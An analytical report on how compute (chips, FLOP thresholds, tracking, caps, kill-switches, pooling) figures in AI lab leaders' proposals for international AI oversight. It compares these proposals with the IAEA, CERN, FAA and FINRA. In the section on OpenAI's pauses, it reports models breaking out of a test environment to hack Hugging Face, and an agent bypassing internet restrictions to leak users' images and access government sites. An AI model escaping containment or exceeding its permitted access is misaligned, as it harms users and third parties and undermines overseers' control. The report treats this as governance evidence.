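# The role of compute in AI lab leaders' proposals for international oversight

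## What compute could do for an international oversight body

Since 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each called for outside oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Between them, they have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN, and American regulators of aviation and finance as examples to follow. Such proposals often involve compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to train or run AI systems. A rule may use compute only to identify which companies it covers, or an oversight body may cap, monitor or cut off compute to help make companies comply.

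### Why regulators look at chips

Compute is easier to govern than the other two inputs to AI models, data and algorithms, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Once data and algorithms are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, and whoever possesses it can cut off a user's access, for example by unplugging it. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, which makes it expensive and fairly conspicuous. Inspectors can also measure compute, because they can count chips and each type has a known speed.

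Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print them, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Nuclear manufacturing is much less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive item listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states control nuclear exports.

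Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses, while the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. Many writers shorten the second measure to "FLOPS", which is easily confused with the first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses both measures, giving 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling on a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second as a figure for a cluster's capacity. A cluster running steadily at that speed would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

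An Nvidia H100, the chip researchers use as a yardstick, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a large training run, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, which a developer could supply with about 2,900 chips working for 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 chips over the same period.

| Size of training run | Chips for a 100-day run | Power for those chips | Chips for a one-year run |
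|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 79,000 |

The power column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. Newer chips are faster, so the actual chip counts are lower, and researchers usually convert them to "H100-equivalents".

### Five jobs for compute

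An oversight body could use compute to decide who falls under its rules and to find undeclared projects. It could also limit compute, withhold it from offenders, or have members pool it.

Governments already use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a rule applies, to decide which AI developers to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would rather go by what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer can know the size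 of a training run before it starts. A high threshold also exempts almost everyone else, since only a few companies can carry out such large runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats compute thresholds as ordinary rule-making, because nearly every field of policy uses thresholds of some kind to set its scope.

*Beyond Training* (2026) calls the pattern "threshold-as-trigger". The threshold determines which companies a rule covers but does nothing more to make them comply. A company may pass 10^25 FLOP as often as it likes, provided it takes on the duties that follow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing regimes rely on self-reported figures, and none has a technical means of verifying them or of confirming that a company has disclosed every run.

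Finding undeclared projects is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because of their cooling plant. Below that size, the rooftop equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Their figure comes from a single study of an image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would probably be detected, and one of 10^25 FLOP probably would not. But if the 10^26 run were spread over a year, it would need only 7,900 chips and fall below the threshold. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept that delay, but a government trying to hide a project might.

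Sales records can help account for chips in clusters that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound still allows for a powerful cluster, since a million H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days.

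An agreement can limit compute directly, so that exceeding a set amount is itself a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found four that name a hard ceiling on a training run. The ceilings range from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), to 10^27 FLOP. These amounts correspond to 290 and 290,000 chips, so depending on where it is set, a cap can affect university laboratories or only a few giant companies.

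*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions on which any such cap depends: dangerous models must need large clusters that someone is monitoring, and the models that developers can train below the cap must be harmless. Training that links many small sites threatens the first condition, and better algorithms threaten the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspections and continuous monitoring can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. However, this does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, so a limit on total FLOP also requires evidence of how the chips are used. One suggestion is to rerun part of a declared computation and check whether the results match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that outsiders can still account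 for compute less intrusively than for alternatives such as electrical power or algorithms.

Withholding compute as a penalty depends on a chip's holder being able to keep others from using it. The United States already uses export controls to restrict the sale of chips or chip-making machines to certain countries, but as standing policy rather than as the agreed response to a broken rule. Refusing to sell more chips also leaves the offender with the ones it has. Some researchers would address this with hardware that an authority can disable remotely, and four of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a kill-switch. Even that comes late if training has finished, because running a model takes far less compute than training it, and a copy can keep running elsewhere.

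Pooling compute is the least coercive of these uses. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the ways to steer compute towards beneficial work. States would contribute chips or money to a shared facility and decide together what to train there. They would not control a company outside the project that can buy its own chips, unless they had also agreed to block such purchases.

### A test for enforcement

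An enforcement mechanism has four parts: a stated limit, a way to measure it, someone with the right to check, and a consequence for breach. The EU's 10^25 figure doesn't qualify because it is a trigger, not a limit. Chip tracking, or recording where advanced AI chips are and who holds them, supplies only a way to measure. It becomes enforcement when someone attaches a limit to the record, lets inspectors check the record against the chips in the building, and sets a consequence for any mismatch.

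The technical literature is thinnest on what happens after a violation is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into rules, an institution and technical checks, but analyse only the checks. They state that their analysis stops at detection and does not specify the response. A regime can also be strictly enforced even if compute only determines whom its rules cover. For example, a government could use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which companies must pass a safety test, then enforce the requirement by fining those that fail.

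### The institutions that serve as models

The IAEA is the usual comparison for an international AI oversight body because it counts nuclear material. A state that accepts its safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. According to the IAEA's overview, they audit a plant's records against the state's reports, verify the inventory, take environmental samples, and install seals and cameras. More than 140 states have safeguards agreements. Routine inspections cover only the points in a plant through which nuclear material should flow. A separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, but states don't have to sign it.

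When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's 35-nation board calls on the state to correct it and reports it to the United Nations Security Council. The agency's own sanctions under its Statute are weak. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a persistent offender from the privileges of membership, but these measures hurt only a state that wants something from the agency. Only others can impose fines or embargoes or use force.

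Iran is the current test of IAEA oversight. In June 2025 the agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The board reported the breach to the Security Council only in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged action there unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, hold vetoes. Before the strikes the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. As of 19 November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).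 The limit and the measuring technique are as good as any in arms control, but inspectors could check only as long as Iran let them, and the agency had no penalty of its own to impose.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to applying nuclear inspection methods to AI because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent. This is a strong objection to inspecting capabilities, but it is also the best reason to inspect chips, which can be counted. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. They concede that chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, and that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to a finished model that anyone can copy and run. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that most analyses of an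 "IAEA for AI" stress such limits.

CERN is a precedent for only one of the five jobs, pooling. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines it to running shared laboratories for particle physics and sponsoring cooperation in research. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income. CERN sets no limits on what members do in their own laboratories, so it has nothing to check or punish. It may do no military work and must make its results generally available, a duty that would be awkward to copy if the result were a dangerous model.

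The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft before it reaches the market. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases, in which the agency and the manufacturer settle the rules for a particular design, agree how to show compliance, and then inspect and fly the aircraft. The FAA issues one certificate for the design and another for production. It delegates some of this work to approved people and organisations outside the agency, under its supervision. Certifying a new type of aircraft takes between five and nine years, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*; AI development moves much faster. The standard concerns how safely the product performs, and the FAA enforces it by refusing certificates. An AI regime that worked this way would use compute for little beyond deciding which models must apply for a certificate.

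FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, supervises American stockbroking firms. It is a private non-profit body funded by its members' fees. FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot* stresses that it is not part of the government, although a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. FINRA examines each firm at least every four years, and riskier firms as often as every year. It can order a firm to compensate investors, suspend it or expel it. Its power to punish its members depends on federal law. As FINRA explains, a firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is currently the only one, so expulsion is a serious threat.

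## Altman and OpenAI: from an atomic-energy-style agency to shared standards

In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. They suggested that tracking compute might make it workable. OpenAI still calls for international coordination, but by late 2026 it wanted to base rules on what models can do, and its detailed proposals focused more on shared standards than on an agency.

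### The 2023 superintelligence post

Altman wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans.

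OpenAI's leaders preferred to let the development of superintelligence continue under supervision. They argued that the benefits were too large to give up, the cost of building it fell every year, and the number of developers was growing fast. Stopping them all, they said, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

The supervisor would be "something like an IAEA", an international authority over any project above a threshold of capability "or resources like compute". It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model, and set security requirements. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law. The three also wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each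 country.

Compute has two roles in this plan. First, it can trigger oversight, though it is apparently a second choice, since the three put it in brackets after capability when they described the threshold. Second, it can help an agency find large projects. They wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the idea workable. An agency that knew where large amounts of chips and electricity were going would know which companies to visit.

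Of the four parts of an enforcement mechanism, the post supplies only an authority with the right to inspect and a hint of how to measure. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave no figure for the threshold and no method for tracking compute. Their inspectors would examine AI systems, but they did not mention visiting data centres or counting chips. They also named no penalty. They listed restricting deployment among the authority's ordinary powers, and did not explain what would happen to a company or state that ignored the restriction.

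The three wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They did not repeat the alternative of a compute threshold here, so a small developer could not be sure before training a model whether the model would be exempt.

The post also suggests two ways for the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, which resembles pooling, although the post does not mention sharing chips. Or the developers could agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year, which is the closest the post comes to a rule that a company could break.

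Three months earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use for new models. He also wanted independent audits before release and thought governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

A limit on compute growth is much easier to write down than a limit on capability growth. Suppose developers agreed that their largest runs could at most double in size each year. A company that had reached 10^26 FLOP would then need more than three years to reach 10^27, and an inspector could check the size of its runs against the limit. To limit capability growth, the parties would first have to agree on a way to measure capability, and the May post offered none. As with any compute cap, developers could still get around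 the compute rule with better algorithms.

### Altman on where to draw the line

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, six days before the superintelligence post. He asked for a US agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit them. He said a threshold based on compute would be easiest, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He said he would prefer to list dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, and cover any model that had them.

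Altman's testimony comes closer to enforcement than the post does. It includes a requirement (passing the tests), a way to measure compliance (the tests themselves), a checker, and a serious consequence, since a company without a licence could not continue operating. But compute would only determine which companies had to apply for a licence, and Altman already considered it the cruder way to choose them.

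Altman returned to the size of the computer on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, this time measuring it in dollars. He backed an international agency that would ensure safety testing of the most powerful systems, and said he would be content if it looked only at models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. If a chip costs $40,000 including networking and buildings, $10 billion buys 250,000 of them. At the H100's speed, they could complete a run of almost 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Probably no company was training on a cluster that large at the time. Altman wanted to spare start-ups the burden, and a threshold that high would certainly have done so, while still using the size of the computer to trigger oversight.

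### From an agency to standards

By November 2025, OpenAI was putting more weight on agreements among the labs themselves. In a post that month, *AI progress and recommendations*, it urged frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, and perhaps on common standards for evaluating whether people can control an AI system. It compared the process to the development of building codes and fire standards, and said public oversight should be "commensurate with capabilities".

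Altman continued to make the nuclear comparison in his speeches. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he told delegates that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly as circumstances changed.

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave such a body a harder task (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they thought commercial and national rivalry would make it hard for anyone to slow down alone. They therefore wanted an international organisation to make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. But they did not explain how it would do this, say when slowing should begin,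 or mention compute, chips or inspections. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted an authority with a right to audit developers, and had at least suggested what it might track.

Altman came closest to naming a consequence for breaking the rules in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his proposal for a forum that sets standards, analyses risks and makes the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The penalty would then be exclusion. If "the technology" included chips, exclusion would mean withholding compute from offenders, but the quoted passage does not mention chips. As with the IAEA's power to cut off assistance, the threat would be weakest against those who need the forum least. China, which trains strong models of its own, would have less to lose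 than most.

In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and rules for reporting incidents. He also wanted shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then do the same. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups or researchers. "Well-resourced" presumably implies a great deal of compute, but Lehane gave no threshold in FLOP or dollars.

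The state laws that OpenAI supports nonetheless introduce a compute threshold. Lehane listed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among them, and OpenAI had praised both in its June 2026 policy agenda for, among other things, holding developers accountable if they fail in their safety duties. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI is asking for capability-based rules while endorsing a law triggered by compute. The two positions are compatible because Lehane presented the state laws as a stopgap until Congress acts, but they show that OpenAI can accept a compute threshold set by a legislature.

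Lehane also endorsed four more California bills on OpenAI's behalf. One would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. A third would require companies that synthesise genes, and manufacturers of the machines that do it, to follow federal screening standards. Lehane welcomed this as a physical safeguard against biological attack. Some researchers want the same kind of control for chips, with a duty placed on the few suppliers of equipment that a dangerous project needs, but Lehane proposed nothing similar for compute.

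OpenAI published the international counterpart, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), the company wants the United States to lead through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), national industry bodies and the network of AI safety institutes that other countries have founded. The standards would apply to frontier models, as measured by capability benchmarks, and to automated AI research. They could cover how much research AI does on its own inside a company, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents.

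OpenAI said these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for such licences. OpenAI correctly cited aviation as a field in which countries share technical standards without giving up their authority, but those standards matter because a national regulator such as the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft that fails them. OpenAI's proposal lets each government decide whether to enforce the AI standards in a similar way. Altman took the same message to the UN Security Council that week, and OpenAI has joined Google and Anthropic in planning a standards body for the industry.

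### OpenAI's own pauses

While it was making these proposals, OpenAI twice slowed its own work. In August 2026 it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. One reason was that in July its models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, which is that early evidence suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Meanwhile, OpenAI moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

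The fullest account of the August pause is in Chinese, by 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Some work had resumed by the time OpenAI announced the pause, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was using smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It had also extended its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the compute used to run the monitored models, so safety work competes with other work for chips. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

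The second pause came in September and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. An AI agent working on a search task had found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. It reached a public chatbot service and leaked users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

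These pauses are good evidence that a leading lab can slow down without any limit on compute, but poor evidence that anyone else could make it do so. OpenAI wrote the threshold, measured its own model against it, and decided when to stop and restart. Some online commenters whom 刘 cites complained that outsiders could not see whether the promised safeguards were in place, and others suspected that a lab might blame safety for a training run that was going badly. Counting chips would not have resolved either concern, because OpenAI kept smaller runs going and its chips were presumably in use throughout.

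OpenAI's leaders seem to accept that voluntary restraint is a stopgap. In an essay of 6 September, Pachocki argued that slowdowns should be "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, and that governments must coordinate as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the nuclear and aviation industries use, though OpenAI conceded that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

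Such a requirement would apply during training, which matters because the July and September incidents both happened before any release. Tracking compute would help enforce it, because an authority can demand paperwork for a training run only if it knows the run exists.

### Chips as a weapon, and limits relative to people

Chips did come up in October, in a scenario that Altman wants to avoid. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese retelling of that report, lists them as an IAEA-like regulator, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it can stop its competitors. In the words of The Information's headline, that company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. This would be the crudest form of compute denial, with a private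 firm acting without any rule authorizing it. Altman rejected that option and leaned towards the international regulator.

He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree. 虎嗅网 says the regulator would let developers continue until a model reached a certain capability and then inspect it, though this detail may be the outlet's own interpretation. If it is Altman's, he has kept the inspections from the 2023 proposal but dropped its compute threshold.

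On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also argued that the rules must be shared, so that a cautious lab does not fall behind a reckless one.

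This revives the 2023 limit on capability growth, but defines it as a distance from human ability rather than a rate per year. OpenAI has also filled one of the gaps by suggesting perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the scale. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. 凤凰网 adds that they gave government no part in the plan, unlike Amodei, who had called for legislation a few hours earlier.

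The Canadian writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the post's title, dismissed the two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves can still bind a company if somebody else decides when to move it, as central banks do with the capital that lenders must hold. But the objection holds for the post as written, because the only candidates to make that decision are the labs themselves and an unspecified "society".

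### How far compute has faded

Set side by side, the texts show what OpenAI has added since 2023 and what it has dropped.

| Text | Limit | Way to measure | Who checks | Consequence | Job for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Growth of training compute, no figure | FLOP, by implication | Independent auditors | None named | Cap; deciding which runs governments hear about |
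| OpenAI, May 2023 | Yearly growth of capability, no figure | None for capability | International authority | None named | Trigger; finding large projects |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | None | None | None named | None named | None |
| Lehane, 9 September 2026 | Federal safety requirements, still to be written | Common tests | Independent assessors | Left to Congress | None, except in state laws he supports |
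| Standards proposal, 21 September 2026, as Constantin reports it | None that binds | Capability benchmarks | Left to governments | Left to governments | None reported |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November 2026, as Constantin reports it | Capability relative to people, no first level | Perplexity | None named | None named | None reported |

Compute plays a smaller role in OpenAI's later proposals, although it was never as prominent as the IAEA comparison suggests. The company proposed a cap on compute only once, in half a sentence of the February 2023 essay, and had replaced it with a cap on capability growth by May. No proposal in the table has all four parts of an enforcement mechanism. The later proposals are better on measurement but drop the international authority with a right to inspect.

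Neither Altman and Pachocki nor Lehane explained why compute had disappeared from the proposals. The closest thing to a reason is Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that compute is the easier test but capability is the more accurate one. Lehane's principle that obligations should be proportionate to capabilities and risks also favors testing capability. The superintelligence post's observation that such systems become cheaper to build each year is another reason not to rely on compute, since cheaper training eventually lets dangerous models fall below any fixed threshold.

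A commercial motive is also possible. In June Altman and Pachocki promised to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. That would take an enormous number of chips, so OpenAI would have little reason to invite limits on them. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has made a real sacrifice by pausing its own training.

These are reasons to prefer capability as the threshold, but in 2023 OpenAI also proposed using compute to find the projects that would need oversight. A benchmark can measure only a model that someone has submitted for testing. The authority proposed in the superintelligence post was meant to oversee every project above the threshold, including any whose developers wanted to stay hidden, and the post's only method for finding them was tracking compute and energy. OpenAI's later proposals do not include a replacement for this method.

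## Hassabis: a CERN for AGI and a standards body that tests models

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed two different institutions. One is an international project like CERN, in which scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. Such a project could bring a vast number of chips under common control, though Hassabis has said little about that. The other, which he set out in July 2026, is an American standards body that would write tests for frontier models and check models against them. It would eventually bar failing models from the US market. This penalty is clearer than any in OpenAI's recent proposals, and it requires no limit on compute.

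### From safety research to the last steps

In October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit, Hassabis described three institutions to The Guardian. The first would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The second would be an international "Cern for AI safety" to do research, and the third, "maybe" one day, would be an equivalent of the IAEA to carry out audits. He warned that none of these comparisons applied directly to AI. He also imagined that a model could earn a safety Kitemark, the British label for products that meet a standard, by passing 1,000 or even 10,000 tests. He has since developed this testing idea further than the others.

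*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared three months before Hassabis mentioned the IAEA to The Guardian, and three of the paper's eleven authors worked at his company, Google DeepMind. It described four possible bodies. One was a safety project like CERN that would give scientists compute and access to advanced models. Another would set standards and might monitor compliance, possibly by detecting and inspecting large data centres in partial imitation of the IAEA. The researchers were cautious about this because states find intrusive monitoring harder to accept.

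In 2025 Hassabis talked more about the need for cooperation than about its form. At the Paris AI summit in February, he said rules for AI had "to be international" but had no specific plan, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on safety. Asked in April what kept him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation, among companies and researchers as well as countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI" (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025).

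Hassabis returned to the idea of a CERN for AGI at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. He said he had always hoped that, as AGI came near, researchers would complete the final steps together in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what the technology was for. This project would build AGI, a much bigger job than the safety research he proposed for a CERN-like project in 2023.

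Hassabis made his answer conditional, saying that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Wright thought this made the answer easy to give, since nobody expects every competitor to agree. That seems fair, and his proposed CERN for AGI has the same weakness, because Hassabis thinks it also needs international cooperation that doesn't yet exist.

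At another Davos session that week, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis asked for minimum safety standards for deployment and perhaps a slightly slower pace. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told the panel that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". Amodei, also on the panel, was the one who brought up chips, urging the United States not to sell them to China.

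Hassabis also makes the IAEA comparison in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings (transcript published by Versolexis). Asked what he would do for AI safety with a magic wand, he wished for an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency". National AI safety institutes would feed into it, and researchers would help choose its benchmarks. It would test, for example, whether models can deceive people or produce output that humans cannot read. It would examine how models behave, whereas the IAEA starts from an inventory of nuclear material.

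In the same interview Hassabis called compute the biggest bottleneck in AI. Labs need it both to train larger models and to do research, because a new algorithm has to work at a reasonable scale before anyone can trust it in the main system. If he is right, limiting chips would slow both training and research, though he didn't suggest limiting them for that purpose.

### What a CERN for AGI would mean for chips

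People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several different projects. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes one civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites. Sastry and colleagues distinguish three kinds of facility: one that supplies compute to any large AI research project, one that trains frontier models, and one that works only on safety. Hassabis proposed the safety version in 2023 and something like the frontier version in 2026, which would require far more chips.

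The shared project would need about 290,000 H100s to carry out a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is under 2 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, so governments could buy that many without taking any from the companies' clusters. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that, if past trends continue, a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take about 58 million H100s running for 100 days. Newer chips do several times as much work, but the project would still need a large share of the world's supply. It would have to take over much of what the leading companies now own, and they would find it hard to compete with the chips they had left.

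So pooling could restrain rivals without any rule against them, but only if the project were enormous. Hassabis did not say in any of these interviews how large the project should be, who would supply the chips, or whether Google would hand over its own. He also did not say that companies outside the project would have to stop.

The omission matters because a CERN for AGI could become one more competitor if rival projects continued. Hassabis worried at Davos that separate projects would race each other and make safety harder to achieve. Sastry and colleagues suggest that consolidation could be a more efficient way to ensure safety and security if each additional frontier developer brings large risks from the start. That gain also depends on other developers joining the project or shutting down.

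*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes an exclusive version, in which the consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute threshold. The paper suggests 10^24 FLOP, which a few hundred chips can reach. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Members would also keep a directory of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

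Hausenloy and colleagues use compute as a means of enforcement, and their proposal contains all four parts of the mechanism. They did not address whether the ban is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce it, and they conceded that better algorithms would force members to keep lowering the limit. They also accepted that putting all the work in one place might slow safety research. But their proposal includes a plan for making rivals stop, which Hassabis's description of a CERN lacks.

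### The July 2026 framework

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that the United States could start alone. It would be like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it and industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis wanted most of its board members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats.

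The body would first decide which models to cover. It would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". The rules could apply to models from any country, whether closed or published. Models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Because the thresholds are based on capability, developers would not know before training whether they were covered.

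Hassabis did not explain who would run the qualifying benchmarks on a model whose developer wanted to avoid attention. He expects labs to want the label, which he told Axios would be a "prestige kind of asset to have". That may well be true of a start-up looking for investors, but a company that expected its model to fail the safety tests would have less reason to seek it.

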